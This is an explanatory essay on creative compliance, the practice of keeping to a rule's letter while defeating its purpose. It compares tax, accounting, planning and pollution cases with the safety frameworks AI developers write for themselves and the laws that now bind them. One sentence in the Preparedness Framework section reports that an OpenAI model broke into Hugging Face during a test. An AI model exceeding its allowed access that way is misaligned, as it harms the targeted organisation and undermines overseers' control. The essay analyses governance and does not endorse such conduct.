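# Creative compliance and the rules AI developers write for themselves

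## What is creative compliance, and which rules do AI developers write for themselves?

Creative compliance means arranging conduct to fit the letter of a rule while escaping the effect its makers intended. Doreen McBarnet, a legal scholar who has studied the practice since the 1980s, describes in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem* (2001) four ways people respond to a tax bill. Some taxpayers pay willingly (committed compliance). Some grumble but pay (capitulative compliance). Some invent expenses, deal in undeclared cash or carry it abroad (non-compliance). And some, if they can afford it, have lawyers rework the legal form of what they are doing until they can claim that it falls outside a rule that would cost them money or inside one that would save them money (creative compliance).

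In one British example, the government proposed to start charging value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, on domestic fuel, which had been exempt. Some institutions, including university residences, responded by selling their boilers to a separate company, though the boilers stayed in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the VAT and reclaimed it, as a commercial business may. It then sold the residence hot water, which carried no VAT, so the residence avoided the tax.

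The tax authority does not get the money, just as if the university had lied about its fuel, but the university can claim that it acted legally. People who use such schemes call them "not illegal" or "perfectly legal", and McBarnet treats the availability of that defense as the essence of the practice. Nobody can say whether the claim is right until a court has ruled, but it often succeeds because no one contests it. If someone does contest it and the scheme fails, its users may still escape the penalties and stigma of fraud because they tried to apply the law rather than ignore it. McBarnet has called this "fraud insurance".

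The defense also undermines the usual methods of enforcement. The Australian Taxation Office, which McBarnet was studying, followed the common regulatory practice of trying persuasion first and keeping heavy sanctions for those who go on breaking the rules. This works when both sides know who is breaking them. But if a taxpayer claims to have complied, the agency cannot impose a sanction until it has established that they did not. McBarnet describes this as a shift from a problem of enforcement to one of enforceability.

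Tax lawyers already had older terms for a similar distinction: *avoidance* relies on the wording of a rule and is claimed to be lawful, while *evasion* breaks the rule and usually hides the breach. Creative compliance is avoidance extended from tax to law in general. The line between avoidance and evasion is sometimes disputed, and *avoision*, a blend of the two words, names conduct that falls on it. McBarnet does not use that term but gives a good candidate for it. Several Australian barristers ran up tax debts in the millions and then went bankrupt, with the Tax Office as their only creditor. Under tax law this was simple non-payment, but bankruptcy shielded them from its sanctions. Critics suspected that the barristers' assets were still in the family and at their disposal. If so, the barristers had broken tax law and used bankruptcy law creatively to escape the sanctions.

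All of this assumes that an outsider can identify a rule's purpose from its text and from what its makers said when they made it. If the purpose is unclear or disputed, an accusation of creative compliance may just be a complaint that someone read the rule differently.

McBarnet studied tax avoidance in Britain and, with Christopher Whelan, creative accounting, the use of accounting rules to make a company's published figures look better. She later worked on the Australian tax system as a visiting fellow at the Australian National University. Her account of creative compliance rests on long interviews from these projects with lawyers, accountants, business people and officials, including staff of the Inland Revenue (then the British tax authority) and of the bodies that set and police accounting standards. The interviews are good evidence of how advisers build and justify schemes, since the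 people describing the work are the ones who do it. McBarnet calls creative compliance pervasive among leading companies, and the cases make that believable, but interviews cannot measure how common it is.

McBarnet attributes creative compliance to two causes. The first is the nature of law, in that legislators compromise, drafting is fallible, and words have more than one meaning. The second is an attitude that treats law as "a material to be worked on" and not as a policy to carry out. Neither cause is specific to tax, and she expects creative compliance in any field where those subject to a rule have the motive and the resources to resist it legally. The companies that build the most advanced AI models have plenty of both, but they are an unusual case because they write many of the rules they are subject to.

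### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to make stronger protection necessary. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for revising the framework.

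The three best-known frameworks share this basic design but differ in how strictly they bind the developer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models. It is built mainly around Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, sets each level by identifying the main routes to a severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. In April 2026 it added a further tier in some domains, the Tracked Capability Level, according to a note on its announcement page (Google DeepMind, 2025).

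Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The policy's central table lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a chemical or biological weapon. For each threshold, it summarizes what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Earlier versions of the policy promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace.

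OpenAI has kept closer to a plain "if this capability, then this safeguard" rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two triggers, High and Critical, and the framework states the required response to each.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then apply its High standard of security controls, add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it widely inside the company. A model reaches Critical if it either finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human help, or devises and carries out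 new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

People decide how to respond to the trigger. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

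The Critical row came into use in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI discussed both the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which another of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training for about two weeks, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging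 Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now said that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it would rewrite the framework.

On 1 September, OpenAI firmly concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with strengthened protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

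The framework led OpenAI to slow its work and spend money on safeguards. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires roughly a fifth more computing. But OpenAI also wrote the trigger, ran most of the tests, judged that the results met it, decided which safeguards were enough, and announced a rewrite of the rule while it was in operation. OpenAI is also the first to interpret the row, which can be read in different ways on whether pausing some activities counts as a "halt".

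Anthropic's arrangements are similar, and more explicit about interpretation. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer and the chief executive propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It keeps a public log with a reason for each change (Anthropic, 2026). Several changes added checks, such as the power it gave the Trust in April to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Still, Anthropic's board can amend the company's own rules, whereas the taxpayers in McBarnet's research could not amend the tax code.

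### What the law adds

Until recently a developer that ignored its framework risked its reputation and little else. Three legal instruments have changed that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, secures its models against theft and engages with third parties. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that the commitments in the published framework are legally binding and that breaking them can bring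 a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Beyond the framework, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The statute protects employees who report a breach, including a breach of the company's own published policy.

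New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles SB 53 but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires more detail in the framework.

The European Union's AI Act also imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out ways to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the Commission was scheduled to start enforcing the Act's duties in August 2026.

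The Code is more prescriptive about triggers than SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The Code directs signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of new models, except those that are "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones. Under both regimes, the state requires developers to have rules, and California punishes departures from them, but developers still write most of the content. They may also choose which document carries the legal duty, since both Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) address legal requirements in documents separate from their main frameworks.

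Because of that division of labor, it is an open question whether McBarnet's findings about rules made by the state apply to rules a company makes for itself. The taxpayers and accountants she studied were interpreting words that someone else had written, and an outside authority could at least dispute their reading. A company that drafts its own rule might have less reason to get around it, because it chose a rule it could accept, and less need to, because it can leave gaps in the draft or amend the text when it becomes too restrictive. Once a statute attaches a fine to breaking the framework, the developer also has a reason to promise less and to word its promises carefully.

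## How do firms obey a rule and still defeat its purpose?

To take a client outside a rule without breaking it, an adviser first reads the rule closely for the features McBarnet lists. A gap lets the client ask, "where does it say I can't do that?" Exemptions, exceptions and exclusions, which she calls the "ex-files of law", describe arrangements the rule doesn't cover, so the client can restructure its affairs to fit one. Precise definitions and thresholds show where the rule stops applying, so the client can arrange to fall just outside it. Firms also split one activity into several, rename it, or behave well only while someone is measuring.

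Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, sort similar conduct by how much of a law the firm escapes: all of it, some of its provisions, or only the heavier duties attached to a particular category. They write about the EU's AI Act but take many examples from older fields. They count conduct as avoision only if the firm follows the letter of the law, works against its intent and gains by doing so. It is doubtful whether several well-known examples, including one of their own, work against the law's intent.

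### Using a gap

Firms can also use a rule's geographical limits to avoid it. In 2001 McBarnet reported that the North Sea oil industry was avoiding national insurance, a British payroll charge that employers and employees both pay, by transferring UK staff to overseas agencies. A payroll charge has to apply to an employer, and moving the employment abroad can put that employer outside the rule's reach even if the work stays the same.

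Other supposed gaps are harder to classify. According to Yew and colleagues, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. But plant breeders had used radiation for decades before the EU had any such rules, and EU legislators knowingly excluded the older methods because they had a long safety record. A breeder who relied on that exclusion was doing something the legislators had decided to allow. When a rule does not cover something, the drafters may have missed it or left it out on purpose, and readers often cannot tell which from the text alone.

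### Fitting an exemption

Drafters write an exemption with a particular kind of case in mind, but its wording can fit other cases too. The international rules on whaling allowed hunting for scientific research, and Japan killed about 330 whales a year under that exemption, an example that Yew and colleagues take from the security writer Bruce Schneier. They also mention American companies that, when sued for patent infringement, invoked a defense the courts had created for experimental use. The courts refused to extend it to these companies, whose activities were meant to raise revenue.

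British bankers' bonuses show what happens when the government tries to close an exemption by naming the thing that slipped through. McBarnet tells the story in three steps:

1. An employer who paid a bonus in cash owed national insurance on it, and so did the employee. No contributions were due on shares, so financial firms began to pay large bonuses in shares. The shares had a clear value, and the employee could sell them at once.
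2. The government extended national insurance to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange".
3. Firms began to pay bonuses in fine wine. Wine also had a clear value and a ready market, but no recognised exchange traded it.

The government tried to anticipate further avoidance by taxing a whole class of assets that included shares, rather than adding shares alone to the list of taxable payments. But it defined the class by where an asset was traded, while employees cared only about how easily they could turn it into cash. Firms could therefore avoid the rule by paying employees in any asset that was easy to sell but traded elsewhere. McBarnet calls this a "cat and mouse game", because each new rule gives advisers new wording to exploit.

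### Working to a definition

McBarnet calls it "working to rule" when firms use precise rules by shaping an activity to fall just inside or just outside a definition or threshold. Her main example, from research with Christopher Whelan, is the *orphan subsidiary*, a device that well-known British companies used routinely in the 1980s.

A parent company had to publish accounts that covered its subsidiaries as well as itself, so that investors could see the profits, losses, assets and debts of everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A in either of two situations:

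- A owned more than half of B's equity capital.
- A controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

Suppose that A wanted to use B for a risky venture, such as a takeover financed mostly by debt, but keep B's debts and possible losses out of its own accounts. One of the simplest solutions was for B to issue half of its capital as ordinary shares and half as preference shares. A took the ordinary shares and A's bank took the preference shares. A owned exactly 50% of B, which is not more than half. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board either.

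Each director appointed by A had two votes, and each director appointed by the bank had one. On a board of four, A's two directors would always outvote the bank's two by four votes to two. A therefore controlled the board's decisions but not its membership, and the statute covered only control of membership. The arrangement made the group's published profits and assets look better, which could raise its share price, its managers' performance pay and the amount it could borrow. Parliament broadened the definition in 1989.

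An earlier attempt at enforcement had made the device easier to defend. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors of Argyll, who had included in their group accounts a company that they had not yet fully acquired. The directors argued that they effectively controlled it, so leaving it out would have been misleading. After the case, the Department of Trade stressed that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Advisers concluded that directors therefore had to leave out orphan subsidiaries, which fell outside the definition.

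The American energy company Enron used a similar definition with a lower threshold. Much of its business with related partnerships went through *special purpose entities*, companies or partnerships created for a particular transaction. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry by a committee of Enron's board, explains when a company could treat such an entity as an independent outsider. An owner independent of the company had to control the entity, invest an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and keep that money at risk throughout the transaction. If these conditions were met, the company could record gains and losses on its dealings with the entity and leave the entity's assets and debts off its own balance sheet.

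An outsider therefore had to risk only $3 million in an entity with $100 million of assets. The other $97 million could be debt, and none of it would appear on the company's balance sheet.

From 1993 Enron ran JEDI, a $500 million investment partnership, jointly with the California state employees' pension fund. Because the two partners shared control, Enron did not have to show JEDI's debt as its own. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the pension fund so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership. To keep JEDI out of its accounts, Enron needed a new partner. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, set up a partnership called Chewco, which bought the pension fund's share.

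In November 2001 Enron admitted that its accounting for Chewco and another partnership had been wrong, and it corrected its published results back to 1997. For 1999 alone, the correction reduced Enron's reported profit of $893 million by $248 million and added $685 million to its debt. Powers and colleagues attribute the correction to the "technical failure" of some structures to meet the conditions for independence. They could not compel anyone to testify, and Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who created and managed several of the partnerships, declined to answer most or all of their questions.

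Enron is therefore an awkward example of creative compliance, because these transactions broke the rules. But William Powers, who chaired the inquiry, testified that Enron could have kept the debt off its balance sheet if it had structured the transactions properly (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 107-773*). That possibility matters more for the design of rules than the breach does, because investors would have been just as poorly informed about the debt and Enron would have had a defense.

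### Staying under a threshold

Planning law shows more clearly how firms respond to a numerical threshold, because the size of every project is on the public record. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm in England with a capacity of more than 50 megawatts (MW) was a "nationally significant infrastructure project", so its developer needed consent from a government minister. Developers of smaller farms applied to the local council.

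The national route was slower and more expensive than applying to a council. *6 months on* (Frankham X Alpaca Communications, 2026), by a planning consultancy and a communications firm, estimates that the national route usually took between three and four and a half years, including preparation. Getting permission through a council takes 12 to 18 months if the council approves at the first attempt, or up to 30 months if it refuses and the developer wins an appeal. For a site of about 82 hectares, the national route typically cost between £750,000 and £2 million. The council's fee for a site of that size is about £183,000, although the developer has other costs too.

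Developers responded by keeping many solar farms just under 50 MW. In December 2024 the trade association Solar Energy UK counted 174 solar farms in England, built or planned, with a capacity of 49.9 MW, and found that nobody had proposed one between 50 and 99.9 MW (*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms*, 2024). Savills analysts, writing in IPE Real Assets, found a similar gap. Of 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects that had won permission since 2010 or were awaiting a decision, only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW. Developers who had to pay for the national process anyway built farms large enough to justify the cost.

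It is less clear that the developers defeated the purpose of the threshold. Suppose a network operator offers a developer a 75 MW grid connection, and the developer builds a 49.9 MW farm to keep the decision with the council. At the government's planning figures of 1.6 to 2.25 hectares per megawatt, the farm takes up roughly 40 to 56 hectares less land than a 75 MW farm would. Parliament reserved ministers' attention for large projects, and this one really is smaller. When Lord Hunt, then an energy minister, complained that developers were "artificially capping their capacity", he was objecting to the inefficient use of sites and grid connections. He did not suggest that large farms were escaping scrutiny (Hansard, *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025*, 2025).

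The case for calling it avoidance is stronger where a solar farm's capacity doesn't reflect its size. In the Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312*, a correspondent doubted that a farm with 205,656 panels could have a capacity of only 49 MW. At 300 watts per panel, a common rating for panels of that size, the total would be about 62 MW. But national policy now measures a solar farm's capacity by its inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current used by the grid. A developer can therefore add panels and cover more land without increasing the measured capacity. The developer quoted in the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Mr Grubb* had planned 16 inverters with a combined capacity of exactly 50 MW. When the government consulted on changing the threshold, many respondents suggested using a farm's area or its local impact instead.

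The UK government kept capacity as the measure but changed the threshold. It had proposed 150 MW, and 57% of those who answered the question agreed, but it settled on 100 MW as a better reflection of modern technology. The change took effect on 31 December 2025. Six months later, Frankham X Alpaca Communications listed seven early projects that could use the new route. Two were of 55 and 60 MW, sizes that nobody had been proposing before. The other five were of 98, 98, 99.9, 99.9 and 100 MW, and all of them stay with the council because only projects above 100 MW go to a minister. Seven projects are too few to establish a pattern, and two of the five had begun under the national process. But the change seems to have led developers to propose some medium-sized farms while also giving them a new threshold to stay under.

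In the United States, it is accepted practice for regulators to help companies stay under a threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, a factory or power plant is a "major source" if it has the potential to emit more than a certain amount of pollution. For the main operating permit, the threshold is usually 100 tons a year of a pollutant, and lower for hazardous substances. Major sources face more demanding permit requirements. Regulators calculate a plant's potential by assuming that it runs at full capacity all year, unless an enforceable limit prevents this. The owner can therefore ask for a limit on operating hours or fuel, or a requirement to use pollution controls, that brings the potential below the threshold. The plant is then classed as a "synthetic minor" source.

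A boiler that would emit 150 tons a year if it ran for all 8,760 hours, for example, would emit about 86 tons if its permit allowed only 5,000. Its owner has deliberately worked to the rule, but this is often what the law intends. The threshold exists because large emissions do more harm, and the owner has given up the right to produce them. The regulator knows about the limit and can punish a breach. In the orphan subsidiary, by contrast, A's two votes per director left it with all the control that the definition of a subsidiary was meant to detect.

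A synthetic minor permit can still be a sham. A limit that nobody can check, such as a cap on annual tons with no records of fuel use or operating hours, may change the plant's classification without changing its emissions. An owner might also accept a strict limit to start building quickly, planning to have it lifted once the plant is running. Under US federal rules, the owner gains little by doing this. If a plant becomes a major source only because a regulator relaxed its limit, the owner must go through the review for new major sources as though construction had not yet begun.

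### Splitting one activity into several

A developer who wants the full 100 MW can instead apply for two farms. In 2022 the same agent submitted applications to Newark and Sherwood District Council, in the English Midlands, for two solar farms of 49.9 MW on adjacent sites. The applicants were different companies with the same address, and the land belonged to the same owner. The council asked the Planning Inspectorate, which handles applications for national projects, whether the council should be dealing with them.

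The agency's reply, the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022), shows how hard the question is when a statute gives a threshold for a "generating station" and does not explain where one station ends and the next begins. The Inspectorate knew of no court decision on the point. It suggested several things that might matter:

- whether the farms would share a grid connection or a capacity agreement
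- whether the same contractor would build them at the same time
- whether one company would operate and maintain both
- whether people would see them as a single solar park

The developer said that the farms would operate independently, and the Inspectorate accepted that this was relevant. But it declined to say which process applied and left the council to take its own legal advice. A developer could also arrange most of the items on the list in its favour, at some cost. A second grid connection and a second maintenance contract would make it more plausible that there were two stations, without reducing the land covered by panels.

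The EU Court of Justice has addressed splitting by considering the combined effects of the pieces. EU law requires an environmental impact assessment for projects that are likely to have significant effects on the environment, and for many types of project it lets member states set thresholds. Ireland set some of its thresholds purely by size. Peat extraction, for example, needed an assessment only if it covered at least 50 hectares, so a series of smaller workings could strip a large bog without an assessment. In 1999 the Court ruled against Ireland, holding that a state could not set thresholds by size alone and ignore projects' locations and combined effects, and that splitting projects must not be a way around the law.

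The Court applied similar reasoning to a Spanish railway in 2004. Spain had not carried out an assessment for a section of about 13 kilometers, which it did not regard as a long-distance line. The section was part of a route of about 250 kilometers between Valencia and Tarragona. The Court reasoned that if the length of each section decided the matter, a government could exempt any railway by building it in short pieces.

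The advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to prove why a project was divided. Ten unrelated peat diggers can damage a bog as much as one company with ten subsidiaries, and the Irish ruling covers both. The disadvantage is that a developer can no longer tell from its own plans whether it exceeds the threshold. Someone has to decide which neighboring projects to count, and a developer may reasonably complain that the answer depends on what others are building.

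### Relabelling

Many legal categories depend partly on what a thing is called or how it is presented, and a firm may be able to change those without changing much else. Yew and colleagues give the example of Chrysler, which designed a small family vehicle, sold as a 2001 model, so that American regulators would classify it as a light truck. Light trucks faced less burdensome environmental requirements than passenger cars.

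Enron used the label "hedge" in a way that did more harm. A company hedges an investment by paying an outsider to bear the loss if the investment falls in value. Enron owned stakes in several volatile businesses and had already reported their gains as earnings. It did not want to report losses if they fell, so it made hedging contracts with a group of entities called the Raptors. Powers told the US Senate how these worked:

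1. The Raptors promised to pay Enron if its investments lost value.
2. The supposed outside investor in the Raptors was a partnership run by Fastow, Enron's own chief financial officer.
3. The Raptors' main assets were Enron's own shares, which Enron had provided.

If an investment fell, Enron would receive its own shares back. "Essentially, Enron was hedging with itself," as Powers put it. According to the corporate secretary's meeting notes, the board's finance committee had been told that the arrangement "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P+L [profit and loss] volatility." That meant Enron would still bear the losses but would not have to show them in its earnings.

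The investments and Enron's share price eventually fell at the same time, and the Raptors could not pay. Powers estimated that the transactions had inflated Enron's earnings by more than $1 billion over 15 months, over 70% of what it reported for the period. The committee's accounting advisers considered the treatment improper, so this too went beyond creative compliance. But the people who approved it only needed to believe that the accounting rules would let Enron report as if it had passed its risk to someone else, whether or not it had.

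### Behaving well only when measured

All of these techniques change the arrangement that the rule applies to. A firm can also leave the arrangement as it is and change what the regulator sees. This can be plain evasion, as when Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. But if the regulator announces in advance when it will measure, a firm can change what the regulator sees without tampering with anything.

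The economist Eric Zou studied this using air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency limits fine particles in outdoor air and uses monitoring stations to decide whether each county meets the limits. A county that fails can face stricter permits for its factories and lose federal highway money. Because monitoring is expensive, many stations take a reading only once every six days, on dates the agency publishes before the year begins. By the agency's 1993 figures, a station costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily readings.

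The stations record nothing on the other five days, so Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite estimates of particles in the air, based on how they scatter and absorb sunlight. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the station is running. Zou compared monitored with unmonitored days around 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between the two kinds of day would be hard to explain except by the schedule.

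The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekends and weekdays. Pollution stayed flat across the five unmonitored days.

Several checks support the explanation that people were responding to the monitoring:

| Where Zou looked | What the satellite data showed |
|---|---|
| Stations with readings every day | No gap on the six-day cycle |
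| Stations for hazardous pollutants, mostly on the six-day schedule but with no legal limit to meet | No gap |
| 490 sites where a six-day station closed | A gap of about 2.1% before closure, which then disappeared |
| Stations with readings every three days | A gap of under 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero |

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was more than 7% when a county's air in the previous month had been worse than the annual standard, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. After a monitoring station closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that someone had been holding pollution down on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones, mainly when the county was at risk of failing the standard.

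Zou cannot say for certain who was responding to the monitoring schedule. The satellite data do not identify individual factories, and a single factory has little reason to act alone, since the agency judges the whole county. Local governments may be partly responsible, because they have the pollution forecasts and the most to lose. When the air may be unhealthy, they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. He estimates that the schedule affected only about 100 of them, so the warnings are evidence that some officials had the schedule in mind, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Local industry also seems to matter, since large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and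 often run below full capacity.

It may be that no one in this account broke a rule. Governments are free to warn residents, and factories to slow down, on any day they choose. But the official figure is based on only one day in every six, and people breathe the air every day.

A bolder local government could turn off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) designed a test of whether monitors tend to stop working on days when the same local government has warned of bad air. They first applied it to a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Turning off a monitor to avoid recording pollution would be much closer to evasion, and local governments have the opportunity because they run the equipment that measures whether they meet the standard.

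### What the techniques share

The successful schemes all depended on a precise boundary: more than half of the shares, a recognised exchange, 50 MW, every sixth day. McBarnet observes that the more rigid a definition is, the better it suits such schemes.

Staying on the right side of the line also brought a large gain. A solar developer who added the last fraction of a megawatt could add two years to the project. People do not work to avoid crossing a line when crossing it has little consequence, which is probably why Zou found almost no gap in counties whose air was comfortably clean.

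Finally, firms needed people who knew where a rule's boundary was and how to arrange things around it, and companies paid for that expertise. Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts and separately billed the company $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow partnerships. British companies backed their schemes with legal opinions from leading barristers. Local governments in the United States already had the expertise on staff, since they employed the people who forecast air quality.

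These conditions predict well where firms will cluster near a limit, but they cannot show that a firm has done anything objectionable by stopping there. The owner of a synthetic minor plant has a precise threshold, a good reason to stay below it and an engineer who can calculate how many hours the boiler may run. That owner differs from the parent of an orphan subsidiary because the boiler really does emit less.

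## Do broad principles leave less room for avoidance than precise rules?

If firms avoid rules by finding the exact line and stopping beside it, lawmakers could leave out the line and simply require the result they want. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, compares the two approaches using a pair of texts on how promptly a stockbroker must carry out customers' orders:

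- A *rule*: the firm must execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day.
- A *principle*: the firm must take proper account of its customers' interests and be fair to them.

A broker who wants more time can bundle small orders until they exceed 10,000, so that the rule no longer applies. The rule can also hurt the customers it is meant to protect, because some would get a better price if the broker spread the sale over several days. The principle covers both cases, but a broker cannot tell from it whether two days is too long. Drafters can add definitions and exceptions to make the rule fit more cases, but each addition gives advisers more wording to exploit.

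Louis Kaplow, a Harvard lawyer and economist, analyzed this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards (the usual American word for principles) by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does this before anyone acts. With a standard, each firm has to predict what a court will later decide. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to use. If a rule costs £1 million more to prepare than a standard but saves £1,000 in every case, it recovers the extra cost after 1,000 cases, so rules suit situations that recur often and standards suit rare or varied ones.

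Avoidance changes this calculation because a rule may need replacing soon after it is written. When British banks switched from paying bonuses in shares to paying them in wine, the government had to write a second rule before it had got much use out of the first.

### Can a vague law be more certain?

Most lawyers would accept that principles are harder to avoid than rules, but would object that principles are too uncertain for anyone to plan by. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, agrees that rules give more certainty when the subject is simple and stable, but argues that principles can give more when it is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake. In those areas, well-advised firms exploit each rule, the legislature responds with more rules, and the rules overlap and conflict until it is hard to say which one governs a new transaction.

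*Making tax law more certain* (Braithwaite, 2003) proposes that legislatures make a few overarching principles binding, including one against avoidance. They would still write detailed rules for the most common transactions, perhaps a dozen sets, but as examples of how the principles apply. In a conflict, the principle would override the rule. Under this approach, Parliament might have declared that national insurance was due on pay in any form and given cash and shares as examples. Pay in wine would then have been covered even though no example mentioned it.

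Under this proposal, a taxpayer can follow an example exactly and learn later that the principle required something else. The proposal also depends on judges, who are used to giving precedence to the specific rule, and Braithwaite discusses what to do if they continue. The Australian Treasury began drafting some tax provisions in a similar way. Writing for the Treasury, Pinder argued in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* that the resulting law could be both more certain and less complex, but the paper made the case for a new policy and did not test it.

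### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for them, which governments had negotiated with the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. In most American states, inspectors were checking more than a thousand federal and state regulations, many of which had a set procedure for collecting evidence.

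In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite studied how consistently inspectors applied each system. The Braithwaites had expected the Australian standards to do badly and were embarrassed to describe them to American regulators. To test the standards, they sent an experienced nurse into about 50 homes at the same time as the official inspection team. The nurse and the team separately rated each home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

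Their total scores for each home had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the homelike environment standard, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had compared notes. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes received a "met", so homes were not simply passing everything.

American studies had found much less agreement:

| Place | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Overlap in the problems cited |
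|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations cited by the first |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same time | Both teams cited 58% of deficiencies |

These figures exaggerate the difference. The Australian study counted agreement on every rating, including agreement that a home had met a standard, while the American studies counted only overlap in the faults that inspectors wrote down. Two American teams could agree on 950 regulations out of 1,000 and still have little overlap in the other 50. The fairest comparison is with the study of New York and Massachusetts, which had the best American result, because teams there visited together as they did in Australia. Australian inspectors were probably more consistent, but it is unclear from these figures by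 how much.

The 103 inspections observed in the two countries are more persuasive, because they show how precision could produce inconsistency. No American inspector could remember a thousand regulations, and one said that they used 10% of them repeatedly. American teams usually decided first that something was wrong and then searched the list for a regulation to cite, so the same fault might produce one citation or three. They ticked "met" for the remaining regulations, often without having collected any evidence. The long list let inspectors choose how severe a report to write, although it was supposed to limit their discretion. An Australian team could discuss each of the 31 standards and had to explain its ratings to the home.

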